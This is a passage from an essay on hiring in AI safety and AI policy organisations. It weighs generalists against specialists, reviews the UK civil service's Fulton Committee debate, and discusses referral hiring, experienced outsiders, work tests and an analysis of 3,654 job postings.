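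People who try to follow machine learning, European law and Brussels politics at once will recognise the difficulty of keeping up. But the study's generalists were hardly generalists in the sense AI employers use. A mathematician with two papers on integral equations and two on Fourier analysis scores 1 − √0.5, or 0.293, just enough to qualify as a generalist, though anyone hiring for AI policy would call that person a specialist in mathematics.

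The study also measured success by citations, which go to people who produce new results first, whereas an official deciding whether a model is dangerous needs to understand other people's results correctly and in time. Nor did it cover every kind of rapid change, since the Soviet papers added to existing mathematics without overturning it. Teodoridis and colleagues suggest that specialists might lose their advantage when a discovery undermines the foundations of their subject, and they make "no strong claims of generalizability".

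The study is therefore a good reason to keep some people working full-time at the technical frontier. It provides weak evidence about who should brief a commissioner on their findings and none about who should run a fellowship.

### Several professions under one name

One reader of the case made by Kairos and Constellation objected to the word "generalist". The reader did not want research experts chasing visas, drafting press releases, designing invitations, forecasting next month's cash or working out which politician might listen. People already specialise in each of these tasks. A charity that can't find one person to do them all may have written an impossible job description, so its vacancy is not necessarily evidence of a shortage.

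*New talent is coming to AI safety*, by the two career-changers who interviewed AI safety organisations in spring 2026, offers some support for this. In a second round of 25 interviews, five people from other fields said they had seen job adverts that gathered an organisation's unsolved problems into one post. Four said that the titles didn't match the terms used elsewhere, so specialists had trouble finding or understanding the adverts. Fewer said that the field did not yet recognise product management and strategic communications as professions.

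An employer that bundles several skills into one post could get hundreds of applications and almost no suitable candidates, even if none of the skills is scarce. Suppose one applicant in ten is good enough at event planning, one in ten at budgeting and one in ten at communications, and that the three skills are unrelated. Only one applicant in a thousand will be good enough at all three. One organisation in the second round of interviews had received 670 applications for a single post. At these invented odds, it should expect fewer than one suitable candidate on average. Real skills overlap more than this, so the true figure would be higher.

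The shortage may also lie mainly in senior operations posts at young organisations, research management, and jobs that need outside contacts the field has not built. The two career-changers left this possibility open after their first round of interviews, but they had only limited evidence for it. Of the 25 people in the second round, 18 were trying to enter AI safety or had recently done so, and such people have reasons to blame the adverts. Still, if the shortage is concentrated in these posts, a general programme for generalists would train many people for posts that are not hard to fill.

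Employers can answer that they want a quality the list of professions leaves out. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes one organisation that found candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. Another candidate, with a less obviously suitable background, did well by setting priorities, working thoroughly and judging independently. This is one anecdote, but many managers would recognise the quality it describes, and no professional qualification guarantees it.

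The contractor who sees being a generalist as a disposition means something similar, but warns in *A generalist thinks in terms of problems* that beginners who work this way will probably waste a lot of time on things that don't matter much. Employers would therefore need to give beginners some supervision, which is scarce here as well.

Some people can combine technical, policy and operational work well, but "generalist" is a poor term for a job advert and even less useful for counting vacancies. An employer that wants someone to run two conferences a year and manage their budgets would do better to list those tasks in the advert.

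### Britain's long argument about amateurs

People have argued about generalists in the British civil service since the nineteenth century. Reforms that began in the 1850s replaced patronage with competitive examinations. The graduates who came to run the service moved between subjects throughout their careers, and were praised as all-rounders or criticised as amateurs.

*The Civil Service*, the June 1968 report of the Fulton Committee's official inquiry, described the ideal administrator of the time as a "gifted layman" who could take a practical view of any problem, and called the cult of the generalist "obsolete at all levels and in all parts of the Service". It argued that governments now had to make decisions that needed techniques untrained people couldn't use, such as choosing between coal, gas, oil and nuclear power or deciding where to put an airport. Yet the most important officials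 rarely stayed in a job for more than two or three years, and their next one was often in a quite different area.

Scientists and engineers often worked in a separate hierarchy, while generalists kept control of policy and money. A cynical phrase for this was "the expert on tap, but not on top", as a member of the committee's consultancy group later recalled in the New Statesman.

Hansard (1968) records that the government agreed to set up a Civil Service College and abolish the system of classes that fixed each official's prospects, but promised that the professions would remain. Former department heads were less pleased. At least five were due to speak in the House of Lords debate reported in Hansard's *The Civil Service*, where an early speaker agreed with most of the report's recommendations but disliked its tone.

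The Fulton Committee's report gives only partial support to people who want more specialists in AI policy, though it is often remembered as an attack on generalists. The committee criticised officials who had no deep knowledge of any subject and never stayed long enough to acquire it. But it also complained that too few scientists and other specialists had learned to manage projects, staff or budgets. It admired the French *polytechnicien*, an engineer who was also a skilled administrator, and regretted that Britain had not produced a body of such people. Someone who combines technical and administrative skill is a generalist in the sense used in AI policy.

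More than half a century later, critics still complained that officials changed jobs too often. In *The end of the civil service generalist is welcome*, Grama and Thomas argued for longer postings and more knowledge of the subject. They wrote it for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, after it held a discussion with Tamara Finkelstein, the head of the civil service's policy profession. One new reason they gave is that officials who use AI to summarise evidence need enough expertise to notice when the summary is wrong.

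The discussion also produced the best defence of traditional generalists, which is that they have a specialism of their own. Knowing how parliament works, what a minister needs and how to get a decision through several departments is a skill, and the British policy profession now has written standards for it. Aaron Maniam of the Blavatnik School of Government, who took part in the discussion, said that Singapore's senior administrators were "specialists in the business of government". Grama and Thomas agree, and think naming the skill makes it easier to teach. When officials treat it as a "dark art" that people pick up on the job, outsiders find it harder to get in.

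Grama and Thomas want officials to move less often, particularly at senior levels, where turnover is highest. They don't want to end movement altogether, because they think officials who never move may defend their own department's interests and lose sight of how problems connect.

For AI policy, the sensible lesson is to let translators stay with the subject for years and to train them in policy work as deliberately as a law firm trains lawyers. The lesson about power is harder to transfer, because in Whitehall the generalists ran things and the experts advised, whereas Zurek believes that many leaders of AI safety charities are, or used to be, researchers. Zurek also sees little reason to expect a great researcher to be a great leader. If Zurek is right, the risk in this field may be that the people who know how to manage advise instead of lead.

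### Breadth from a team

If nobody can stay expert in machine learning, law and government, an organisation can hire a specialist in each, as the AI Office already does. The experienced professional who imagined a research result passing from a scientist to a regulator gave each stage to a different expert. Teodoridis and colleagues also think generalists and specialists may complement each other inside a company, with the right balance depending on how fast the fields it works in are changing.

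The time a team must spend keeping its members informed rises faster than its size. Among n people there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, so three specialists form three pairs and six form 15. If one person coordinates the six, there are only six conversations to maintain, but that person has to understand the engineer and the lawyer well enough to relay accurately what each says. The other members need less breadth because the coordinator has it.

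Dividing work by profession can also cause serious problems. The civil service that the Fulton Committee examined had 47 general classes of staff and more than 1,400 departmental ones, each with its own entry and usually its own career structure. The committee found that this made organisations cumbersome and slow to adapt to new tasks, and wasted talent. It was an extreme case, made worse by rules that kept people in their class, and a team of six in one office would have far less trouble. But a regulator that puts its engineers in one unit and its lawyers in another could have some of the same problems.

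Specialists also don't always seek out people from other fields. In the mathematics study, specialists in the fast-moving subfields worked more with one another and less with generalists after 1989. They had good reason to, since other specialists understood the new material. Machine-learning researchers may well have the same reason to talk mainly to each other, so a manager who wants them to work with policy staff will probably have to arrange it.

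A simpler obstacle for small organisations is that they can't afford a full team. Kairos, whose programmes include the SPAR research training scheme, had only three staff in January 2026 (Kairos, 2026). A charity of that size might need one day a week each of bookkeeping, recruitment, event planning, communications and reporting to funders, which together make one full-time job. It could give that job to one versatile person. Using five specialists instead would mean finding people who each want to work one day a week, explaining the charity's aims to all of them and checking that their work fits together.

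Part-time specialists still suit some of these tasks. A reader of the argument by Kairos and Constellation suggested that small organisations could share expert staff if there were a better way to match the two. That would work better for hard operations, such as bookkeeping, than for soft operations. One of the residency's organisers, speaking personally, said that newcomers could take months to learn enough about the field to do its core work, and that some never did. A part-time specialist would presumably take longer.

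The argument for teams is therefore most convincing for organisations big enough to have them, but much of the demand for generalists comes from smaller ones. Zurek guesses that at most a few dozen AI safety organisations are founded each year. As long as this continues, some small organisations will probably be looking for versatile staff.

The reader who proposed sharing specialists wondered whether size was the cause. Organisations that accept expert help with finance and personnel early may be the ones that survive and grow, while those whose founder relies on researchers for everything stay small. Nobody has tested this in AI safety, but a funder could test it fairly cheaply by paying for ten small charities to share an accountant, a recruiter and an events team. The charities would then need fewer generalists in total, though each would still need someone who knew what to ask the specialists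 for.

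## The case for hiring experienced outsiders

An organisation can hire someone who has already done similar work in another field, instead of training a beginner or dividing the job among specialists. Critics of how AI safety organisations hire think many such people are available, and that employers overlook them for having the wrong contacts and using the wrong vocabulary.

Many people are interested in this work. On 22 May 2026, a former Google employee appealed on LinkedIn to people who had been laid off and got 27 calls within 24 hours, according to *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post*. One hiring manager in AI safety regularly found at least 20 applicants per round who looked ready for the next stage. Someone at another organisation described turning away exceptionally talented and committed people. Yet in a 2026 career review, 80,000 Hours still lists chief operating officers,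 chiefs of staff, recruiting leads and programme managers among the roles that growing organisations often struggle to fill.

Complaints from rejected candidates don't prove that hiring works badly, because if 20 good people apply for one post, 19 will be rejected however well the employer chooses. Better evidence would be that employers leave posts empty, or give them to weaker insiders, while good outsiders apply. The two career-changers who interviewed people across the field in 2026 found some evidence of this kind.

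### Two rounds of interviews

For their first study, published in April, the two approached about 20 organisations, and 12 replied. By publication they had held seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and received one written answer. The participants were senior staff, mostly at field-building and governance organisations. The interviewers stopped because they ran out of time, and acknowledge that more interviews might have changed their findings.

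The second study drew on interviews with 18 experienced professionals and seven people who either lead organisations or match candidates with jobs. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, in fields such as law, government, healthcare and technology. Most of them came to the study through the first article, which was about how hard it is to enter the field, so people who had found it easy were probably under-represented. The study also didn't separate those who had already found work in the field from those still looking.

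Both interviewers were funding their own move into AI safety. One had run operations at small architecture and IT firms, and applied to four training programmes and got into one. The other, Ismaili, had led technology teams and taught computer science. They started with the idea that the field needed a fellowship for operations staff, and plan to build some kind of remedy themselves. They disclose all of this, but would still gain if employers hired more people like them.

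One critic said that figures on how much the field spends on each role would be more informative than asking people about their difficulties. Ismaili liked the idea but doubted that past figures would describe a market changing this quickly. Until someone collects such figures, the interviews can show how hiring goes wrong but not how often.

### How employers choose now

Four participants in the first study named personal connections as the most common way of hiring, and all but one of the others implied it. Some had tried open rounds, but these brought few applications or candidates who knew too little about the field. A year earlier, gergo (2025) guessed in *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* that 30–50% of paid roles never go through a traditional open round. In a reply, Conor Barnes estimated more than 80% for senior hires and about 20% for junior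 ones. These figures are impressions, but if they are roughly right, an experienced outsider who only answers adverts won't hear about most suitable jobs.

Employers have good reasons for relying on referrals, because a recommendation from a trusted colleague avoids much of the trouble of screening written applications. One interviewee reported spending 30 seconds on each CV. At that rate, reading the CVs for the post that drew 670 applications would take between five and six hours. At five minutes each, it would take about 56 hours. AI has also made written applications less informative. One recruiter met candidates whose CVs matched the advert perfectly but who could not discuss the experience listed on them.

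In a reply to *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026), Ben West, who wanted to hire generalists, described problems with several ways of recruiting them. West wrote that putting "senior" in a job title discourages talented young people, while asking for "highly skilled" applicants mainly tests their self-confidence. Asking only for people who have done the same job before excludes others who could do it. Referrals from people West trusts work well, but West admits that they rule out anyone outside that circle. Mark Aiken, another reader, compared the result to "musical chairs", with the same people moving between the same organisations.

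The interviews also suggest that hiring insiders can cause problems. At one organisation, people without an operations background ran operations as if it were research, and others had to correct their work. Elsewhere, researchers became managers out of duty and learned to manage from courses and AI tools. These accounts are stronger evidence than those of rejected applicants because they come from the employers' side, though each describes only one workplace.

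Employers may struggle to interpret the experience of outsiders who do apply. Three organisations in the second study had difficulty judging credentials from other fields. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that mostly tested whether candidates had attended the right events, joined the right programmes or learned the right words. Nine candidates didn't know what employers were looking for.

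Several people told a public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in American government, that former officials were too rigid for AI safety. The worker replied that public health often means acting on new problems with too little information. It would be odd for a field that wants to influence governments to reject such people on principle, especially since employers surveyed by 80,000 Hours in 2025 named policy experience as one of the hardest things to find.

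### Eight stages in eight months

One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. The stages included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. The candidate would have expected a less demanding process for a more senior post in another industry. Another candidate spent weeks on applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer didn't know what they had submitted.

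The interviewers estimate that if 500 people each spend four hours on an application, they spend 2,000 hours in total, of which the person who gets the job spent four. Even if nine in ten used AI and spent almost no time, the other 50 would still spend 200 hours. Applicants can learn from a test or reuse an answer, so some of that time isn't wasted, but most get no feedback that would help them improve.

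Seven of the professionals thought employers were too cautious, and some had heard employers say that they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. Whether this makes sense depends on how much damage a bad hire does. Suppose an organisation plans two years ahead and measures everything in months of good work. It can hire now, with a 70% chance of choosing well, or search for five more months and raise the chance to 85%. If a bad hire costs the equivalent of four good months, the expected values are almost equal:

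- hire now: 0.70 × 24 − 0.30 × 4 = 15.6
- keep searching: 0.85 × 19 − 0.15 × 4 = 15.55

If a bad hire sets the organisation back 16 good months, perhaps by losing its main funder, searching is better, by 13.75 to 12. The example leaves out the option of replacing a bad hire, and including it would favour hiring now. It also assumes that a longer search finds better people, but an eight-month process may drive away candidates who have other offers.

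Short contracts would limit the damage without a long search. Aiken suggests hiring someone to write a communications strategy or streamline recruitment, so the organisation gets something useful even if the person doesn't stay. One of gergo's readers similarly argues for hiring veteran lobbyists for single projects. Such contracts would suit freelancers and semi-retired people better than someone who would have to give up a permanent job for three months of work.

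Employers agree most about work tests. In the first study, people with opposite views on almost everything else relied on them when hiring for operations, because a test shows what someone can do without the employer having to interpret an unfamiliar CV. But the tests aren't always good. In one account from the second study, a test focused on one set of skills when the job mainly needed another. Several professionals also met interviewers who were new to judging their kind of work, and some of them relied heavily on AI-written questions.

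An employer could check a test by giving it to staff who already do the job well and having someone mark the answers without knowing whose they are. If the best programme managers score no better than average, the test is measuring something other than skill at the job. This check would take a few days, and nobody would have to define "commitment" or "context" first.

### Six months of unpaid work

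Marais, a freelance web designer, became worried about AI in late 2025 and spent the next six months treating paid work "like a side project". Working without pay, Marais led the redesign of one AI safety organisation's events page and rebuilt another organisation's website. Marais also took an introductory course, sought career advice and attended a conference in London, where people confirmed that the field needed web designers. By June 2026, Marais had promising leads but no paid contract.

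Marais doubts that every newcomer should have to do so much. Career advisers often tell people to write in public, but an operations manager's blog reveals little about whether they can run operations. Marais had also heard rumours of organisations taking advantage of people who were worried about AI and willing to work for nothing.

A reader of the account concluded, more harshly, that if employers were desperate for generalists, nobody would have to work unpaid for months to get a job. The reader thought the field looked more like publishing, which is famously hard to enter, and that at most it might be short of highly skilled generalists. This is a fair answer to slogans about a general shortage. It is less convincing against the claim that employers can't recognise the right people, because if that claim were true, good candidates would do unpaid work while posts stayed empty.

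Long transitions also favour people with savings. Three of the professionals in the second study could afford the move but knew others who could not. Marais thinks some tolerance for uncertainty may be appropriate in a field that depends on a few donors. But having savings is a poor predictor of how well someone will manage a budget or a team.

Another reader pointed out that applicants must work out what an unfamiliar group values and present themselves accordingly, which is close to a communications specialist's job. The process may therefore select good communicators and reject engineers or project managers for lacking a skill they would rarely use at work.

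Some outsiders do get in. Joping Chai became people and operations manager at Apollo Research, a safety organisation in London, after working for a consultancy, an online retailer and Singapore's Public Service Division, according to BlueDot Impact. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background to Transition* is by someone who ran a school in Abu Dhabi for ten years, worked in evaluation in London and now has a full-time role in AI safety. But for seven of the professionals in the second study, continuing no longer seemed sustainable. Five had started building something of their own instead.

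### How long it takes to learn the field

Employers disagree most about context. A skilled professional gergo knew applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving, but was rejected in the first round and couldn't see why. After attending a conference on effective altruism, they told gergo, "Oh, I get it now."

According to gergo, such a person should learn about things such as books, prominent people, the history of the movement and many terms, from "s-risk" to "moral patienthood". David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager at a small AI safety and governance group, cares much less about the vocabulary. Kristoffersson wants people to understand the idea of rapid AI progress and take the risks seriously, even if they don't know the phrase "takeoff speed". An employer who agrees could describe a situation and ask what the candidate would do, instead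 of asking about terminology.

Several participants in the first study thought a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist posts in weeks, while professional judgement and outside contacts take years to build. They cited an organisation that hired a senior person with no experience of AI safety to work with outside institutions. The new hire learned what was necessary within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. A manager at a think tank that works on dozens of subjects likewise estimated that learning a new field takes two or three weeks.

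Employers in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) also supported a fairly low bar for hiring. Several of the 38 respondents, all of whom run organisations that work on advanced AI, said that talented applicants, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, could get jobs outside technical research after a BlueDot course or a fellowship. The summary doesn't include the exact number who said this or how well such hires did.

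The residency organiser who said that newcomers can need months, and often never learn enough, was thinking mainly of small organisations, where programme managers make strategic decisions every week. In this organiser's experience, newcomers struggle because they start with badly mistaken ideas about the field's priorities.

Zurek makes a similar point about field-building in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Someone choosing whom to train must predict what employers will need in a year or two, and Zurek thinks nobody can bring the knowledge this requires from another field or get it from a reading group. Zurek acquired it through a six-month fellowship, with a mentor and a base among the field's organisations in California. Yet the review is one of the most thorough accounts of the field's hiring, and Zurek had been in AI safety for only four months when it came out. So someone can learn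 a good deal in four months if they do nothing else and have help.

| Who gave the estimate | Time needed | Work in question |
|---|---|---|
| Several participants in the first study | Weeks | Most generalist posts, for a senior professional |
| Manager at a think tank | Two or three weeks | Managing people and programmes |
| Several leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours | One course or fellowship | Posts outside technical research |
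| Organiser of the residency | Months, often without success | Programme management at a small organisation |
| Zurek | Months of full-time learning | Field-building |

Much of the disagreement disappears when the jobs are considered separately. The successful senior hire dealt with outside institutions, so experience with them was probably worth more than knowledge of AI safety. Hard operations work requires little context, but a newcomer to soft operations may choose the wrong project without noticing. Tom Rowlands, who worked at Open Philanthropy but was speaking for himself, gave grantmaking as an example of a job that takes longer to learn. Someone from quantitative finance might have excellent skills for it but would still have to learn the strengths and weaknesses of different approaches to AI safety.

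Two participants in the first study disagreed about whether outsiders can manage research. One thought a strong project manager without research context would struggle, while the other thought such a person would learn the context in weeks and that seniority mattered more.

The two sides also make different assumptions about how much help a new hire will get. An organiser who had run a small AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand doubted that anyone could learn enough in weeks without a lot of individual mentoring, which few organisations provide. An employer could pair an experienced manager with a younger colleague who knows the field, as gergo suggests for people starting new projects. The manager would run the programme while the colleague checked the strategic choices, at least for the first few months. This would cost part of a second salary, a noticeable expense for a charity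 with three staff.

The same organiser also raised a longer-term objection. An organisation that hires an outsider who doesn't understand its strategy may have to limit how far that person can rise, which could make relations with colleagues awkward. An accountant may be happy to stay in that role, but a good operations manager will expect to become head of operations and help decide the organisation's direction. Another employer might also see the person's experience and hire them for a strategic role that doesn't suit them.

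The objection is strongest at young organisations, where an operations manager can become a director within a year. But it assumes that people learn little about strategy while they work, which seems unlikely for someone who sits in on strategy meetings for two years. Promoting insiders carries a similar risk, as the researchers who became managers out of duty found. An employer could deal with both risks by stating what a person must be able to do before promotion and testing them on it.

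### Commitment first or competence first

Employers also disagree about what to look for first. Some put mission alignment above everything else, because they can teach a committed person about the field but can't easily make someone care. Others look first for professional skill, arguing that most applicants already care enough because salaries are modest and the career path is uncertain.

Commitment and knowledge are easy to confuse. One of Marais's readers, who works in another field, understood their employer's product, its purpose and all the important people involved, but didn't think much of the product and would leave for a better job. A parent who has just become frightened about AI may be committed but know little about the field. If an interviewer tests commitment by asking about books and conferences, the parent will fail, while someone like the reader can pass.

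The order of the tests matters because employers can't give every test to every applicant. If 600 people apply and an organisation can mark only 30 work tests, the first filter determines who takes one. An employer that screens for commitment first will test 30 people who write convincingly about AI risk, some of whom may never have managed a budget. If it screens for competence first, it will test 30 strong managers, but some may see the job as one option among many.

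If employers who put alignment first are right, committed people with little experience should catch up within their first year, while skilled people with weaker commitment should do routine work well but choose worse projects, need more persuading about priorities and leave sooner. If those who put competence first are right, experienced people should run better programmes from the start and stay about as long as anyone else, while committed beginners keep making serious mistakes in managing staff and money. Nobody has followed enough hires to find out which view is right, and both could be right about different jobs.

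A grantmaker told Zurek that funders often hire young people who are already committed because moving a senior AI safety expert into grantmaking takes them away from other valuable work, and experienced outsiders don't always do well. The grantmaker added that qualities such as initiative and commitment have little to do with age, and that people may learn less than expected from years in political advocacy because they seldom find out which of their actions worked.

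The last point applies equally to people inside the field, who also rarely learn whether a grant reduced the risk from AI. It is a reason to doubt anyone's claims to expertise, including those of the grantmaker, who entered the job early in their career, as Zurek notes. An experienced advocate will still know how a ministry makes decisions and which promises from officials to believe.

Some employers may also avoid older applicants because they expect them to be hard to persuade. gergo thinks a manager filling a senior post would often choose someone less experienced to avoid arguing with an older colleague about which risks matter. The academic Geoffrey Miller replied that this was ageism and said he had often met it in effective altruism. Patrick Gruban, who had just turned 50 and worked for a career service in the field, had not had this experience and found people receptive. Two people's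 impressions can't show how common it is. An employer who expects an applicant to be stubborn could easily check by giving them a disagreement to discuss.

Whether employers find experienced field-builders depends heavily on where they look. Zurek wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced candidates outside AI safety, apart from organisers in effective altruism. A reader objected that environmental, labour, religious and health movements had been doing this work for decades. The Sierra Club alone, an American environmental group founded some 130 years ago, has chapters in every state. Zurek replied that such people exist but are hard to find, because they have no common professional network and their job titles don't include the word "field-building". Recruiters do face this problem, but they could start solving it by searching for titles such as "chapter organiser" or "campaign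 director".

### Whether growth will solve the problem

Some participants in the first study expected the field to correct itself. They thought more experienced people would apply as AI safety became better known, and that employers who had worked with a few of them would learn to read their CVs. Something similar happened after the 2018 operations shortage, when effective altruism organisations found it easier to hire from outside. There are also small signs that recruitment is becoming more professional. In June 2026, Impact Ops' *Senior Recruitment Specialist* advert offered a salary of £55,000 to £75,000 for a recruiter dedicated to AI safety.

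Others expected referral networks to persist, because insiders recommend people they know, who then recommend others like themselves. Fellowships connected with effective altruism used to help newcomers show that they belonged. These fellowships count for less as AI safety separates from that movement, and nothing has fully replaced them.

A simple model helps to compare these views. Let x be the share of current staff who came from outside, r the share of new hires who come through referrals, and q the share of outsiders among people hired in open rounds. If staff recommend outsiders in proportion to their own numbers, the share of outsiders among new hires is

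rx + (1 − r)q.

Suppose outsiders make up 10% of current staff, 10% of people hired through referrals and half of those hired in open rounds. If half of all hires come through referrals, 30% of new hires will be outsiders. If 80% come through referrals, only 18% will be. The share of outsiders on staff would eventually approach 50% in both cases, but more slowly with more referrals. If open rounds also favour people who know the right vocabulary, and therefore produce only 10% outsiders, the share will stay at 10%.

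So referrals delay the correction, but whether it happens depends on how employers run open rounds. This is only a sketch, and staff may recommend insiders disproportionately often. Still, it implies that asking employers to stop using referrals would achieve little unless they also changed how they judge strangers. How quickly the field has to grow also matters, because an employer who thinks the next few years are decisive has less reason to wait for habits to change than one who expects decades of work.

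A shared test might speed up hiring. One interviewee described the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship, which tested graduates from any subject on writing, analysis, recommendations and working with others. Those who passed could apply to any federal agency and then had two paid years to find out whether the work suited them. AI safety has dozens of small employers rather than one large one, so they would first have to agree on what to test and then trust the results. They already rely on work tests when hiring for operations, which would be the easiest place to begin.

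### A test that could decide

A study that followed insiders and outsiders through their first year in comparable jobs would resolve much of the dispute. Researchers could recruit organisations about to hire programme managers or heads of operations, and match each outsider with an insider of similar seniority at an organisation of similar size. Before the new hires started, the employers would agree on what counts as doing well.

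At one, three, six and 12 months, each person would get the same kind of realistic problem, such as choosing among five proposed workshops with money for two. Experienced people in the field would mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. The researchers would also record how much help each person needed, whether they stayed, whether their projects finished on time and within budget, and what their colleagues thought. If outsiders matched insiders on the strategic problems by the third month, the people who say "weeks" would be roughly right. If they were still behind after a year, the residency's organiser would have the better case.

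Comparing hired outsiders with hired insiders could mislead, because employers who distrust outsiders may hire only exceptional ones, making outsiders in general look better than they are. An employer could avoid this by tossing a coin when it considers an insider and an outsider equally good. Many employers would refuse, but an organisation that has spent eight months unable to choose between two finalists would lose little by agreeing.

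The other difficulty is sample size. If 70% of one group did well and 50% of the other, detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards would take about 93 people in each group, and the field employs perhaps a few hundred people outside research. With 30 in each group, the study could reliably detect only a much larger gap, such as 80% against 45%. It could detect smaller differences if it used marks on the strategic problems instead of a verdict of success or failure, especially with several marks for each person.

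A funder that supports many organisations could start smaller by asking each to record where each non-research hire came from, how the employer found them, and how well they were doing after a year. These records wouldn't remove the problem of exceptional outsiders, but they would show whether the senior hire who learned the field in weeks was unusual.

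## The skills employers ask for

In interviews, people who hire for AI policy usually describe a mixture of technical, political and practical skills, but their job adverts only partly support this.

### What hiring managers describe

In 2023, an interviewer asked a small number of people hiring in AI governance at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies what kind of staff they wanted. All of them wanted people for policy development, which means drafting specific proposals for what a government or company should do about AI. Chances to influence policy were appearing more often, but few people could take them. The work combines high-level strategy with detailed implementation, because someone has to judge whether a policy would do more good than harm and then work out which official or manager would have to do what.

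The interviewer considered this combination valuable and unusual, although the interviews predate the EU AI Act. A reader suggested that the skill doesn't transfer well between countries, because someone highly qualified to develop policy in Britain could be badly underqualified to do it in Finland.

MATS Research heard in its interviews at the end of 2025 that many technically strong candidates didn't know how government works, including which agencies exist and how officials make policy. The examples were American, such as the difference between Congress and the executive. A European candidate would need to know that the Commission proposes laws while the Parliament and the Council amend and adopt them.

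Beyond what can be learned from a book, the interviewees also meant knowing when a proposal has a chance, how to work with people who disagree and when to accept a compromise. People learn these things by working in or close to government, so MATS Research recommends placing trainees in real policy processes, which it considers far more useful than policy projects done in isolation. It interviewed few people in governance, but it told a reader that it had found demand for people who can turn a general idea into government action. Such people need technical knowledge, judgement about organisations and the ability to explain things to non-experts, much like the translator.

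BlueDot spoke to more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications. They mainly wanted people who could lead work without supervision and who cared about the risks of AI. BlueDot drew up some typical profiles from these conversations. The policy lead has worked directly with government, has a strong network there and has turned complex technical research into clear memos. The communications lead has managed large budgets.

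Profiles like these can exaggerate how much any one employer wants. If one organisation asks for contacts in government and another for technical writing, a profile that combines them lists more than either employer asked for. BlueDot presents the profiles as illustrations. It also says that lack of context is the biggest barrier for capable people entering the field, and recommends its own free 30-hour course as a way to gain that context.

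The 2023 interviewer had heard almost the opposite about junior researchers. Some employers thought they spent too much time learning who was doing what in AI governance, and too little improving their writing and learning facts about law, policymaking and how AI systems work. Knowledge of who was doing what is easy to pick up and carried little weight in many hiring processes. The two accounts are partly compatible, because BlueDot's "context" includes understanding the risks, while the 2023 employers were complaining about time spent keeping track of people and their work.

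### A memo by tomorrow morning

Suppose a minister has to decide by nine tomorrow whether to support a proposal to have outside experts test the most capable AI models before release. An adviser has one afternoon to write two pages on it.

The adviser first needs to judge whether the idea is good. Testing might catch dangerous models, but it might also reassure people falsely or lead companies to release their models elsewhere first. The minister will then want to know which models the rule would cover, who would employ the testers, how long they would have and what would happen if a model failed. The memo needs to cover both the merits and these details, because the minister cannot make a proposal without the details, and an efficient procedure is no use if the test itself is pointless.

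The answers also affect each other. If a country has only a dozen people who can run such tests, a rule that covers 50 models will lead to superficial testing, and the adviser may have to reconsider whether the rule is a good idea. A strategist and an administrator could pass drafts back and forth until they agreed if they had a month, but when there is only an afternoon, it helps a lot if one person can do both kinds of work.

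The 2023 interviewer described this kind of sprint as a normal part of policy work close to government. Such work also requires judging how much detail matters. An adviser can sometimes usefully assess agreements to limit the spread of AI in general, but in other cases the only useful question is whether a particular company should adopt a particular test.

European employers ask for the same ability. The School for Moral Ambition, a non-profit with an office in Amsterdam, advertised for a *Policy Expert AI in Europe*, based in Brussels or Paris, who could work under heavy time pressure "and still make good decisions". Final candidates would spend a paid half day on problems the team was dealing with, and two people would review the results independently.

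### Explaining a test result to an official

Governance work consists largely of explaining technical issues to non-experts, according to MATS Research. Besides writing clearly, the explainer often has to understand the subject well enough to notice what is missing.

Suppose a company reports that its model broke into a test network in 30 of 100 attempts, and an official asks whether 30% is a lot. If every attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times will get in at least once with a probability of

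1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%.

But perhaps the company tried 100 different networks once each, and the model can always get into the same 30 badly protected ones and never into the others. Trying again would then make no difference. The first case is a reason to detect and block repeated attempts, while the second is a reason to repair the weak networks.

Someone briefing the official needs to ask the company which case applies and explain the answer without the formula, but doesn't need to be able to run the test. They also need social skills, because an official who feels stupid after a briefing may not ask for another. MATS's interviewees thought that these skills separated successful policy candidates from strong analysts who struggled.

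### A question an engineer can't answer yet

Employers can hire technical researchers who know nothing about AI governance for some of its technical work, and this goes well if the question is clear. The 2023 interviewer found a shortage of technical people who could handle unclear questions, such as "how good will decentralised AI training get?"

Training the largest models is relatively easy to regulate because developers normally do it in big data centres, which a few companies own and governments can find. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways this could change. A large company might spread one training run over several distant sites, or a community of volunteers might train a model over the internet without central control. A regulator can still contact the company in the first case, but may find nobody responsible to contact in the second.

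An engineer can work on either of these once someone has separated them. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* addresses the second. It concludes that training over the internet is technically feasible at the scale of the leading models and is growing about 20-fold a year, but that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather as much computing power as the leading companies this decade.

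That answer would reassure an official who was worried about volunteers building the world's most capable model, but an official at the EU AI Office might need a different one. Volunteers could pass the AI Act's computing threshold for systemic risk without matching the leading companies. For that official, an engineer can estimate when volunteers might complete a training run of that size, and a lawyer can work out who, if anyone, would count as the provider.

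Whoever divides up the question has to know enough about training to see that the cases differ, and enough about the law to see which difference matters. The 2023 interviewer thought this required technical expertise above all, along with an aptitude for broad strategy. An employer hiring for this work should probably look for an engineer with wide interests before a policy analyst who has read about engineering.

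### What 3,654 postings show

Interviews with a few dozen employers can't show how common these combinations are, so one analyst went through 3,654 postings in AI safety and security that appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026. They came from 540 organisations. The board's staff tag each job with the main skill or skills it needs.

| Skill | Share | Postings |
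|---|---|---|
| Research | 43.0% | 1,571 |
| Policy | 24.4% | 890 |
| Software engineering | 20.7% | 758 |
| Operations | 19.2% | 702 |
| Information security | 18.7% | 683 |
| Management | 14.0% | 512 |
| Outreach | 6.9% | 253 |
| Data | 2.3% | 83 |
| Legal | 1.2% | 44 |
| Finance | 1.2% | 43 |

The figure for operations is too high because the tag included strategy until mid-2024. Since then, strategy has had its own tag, which appears on about 12% of postings. A rough correction lowers the operations figure to about 15%.

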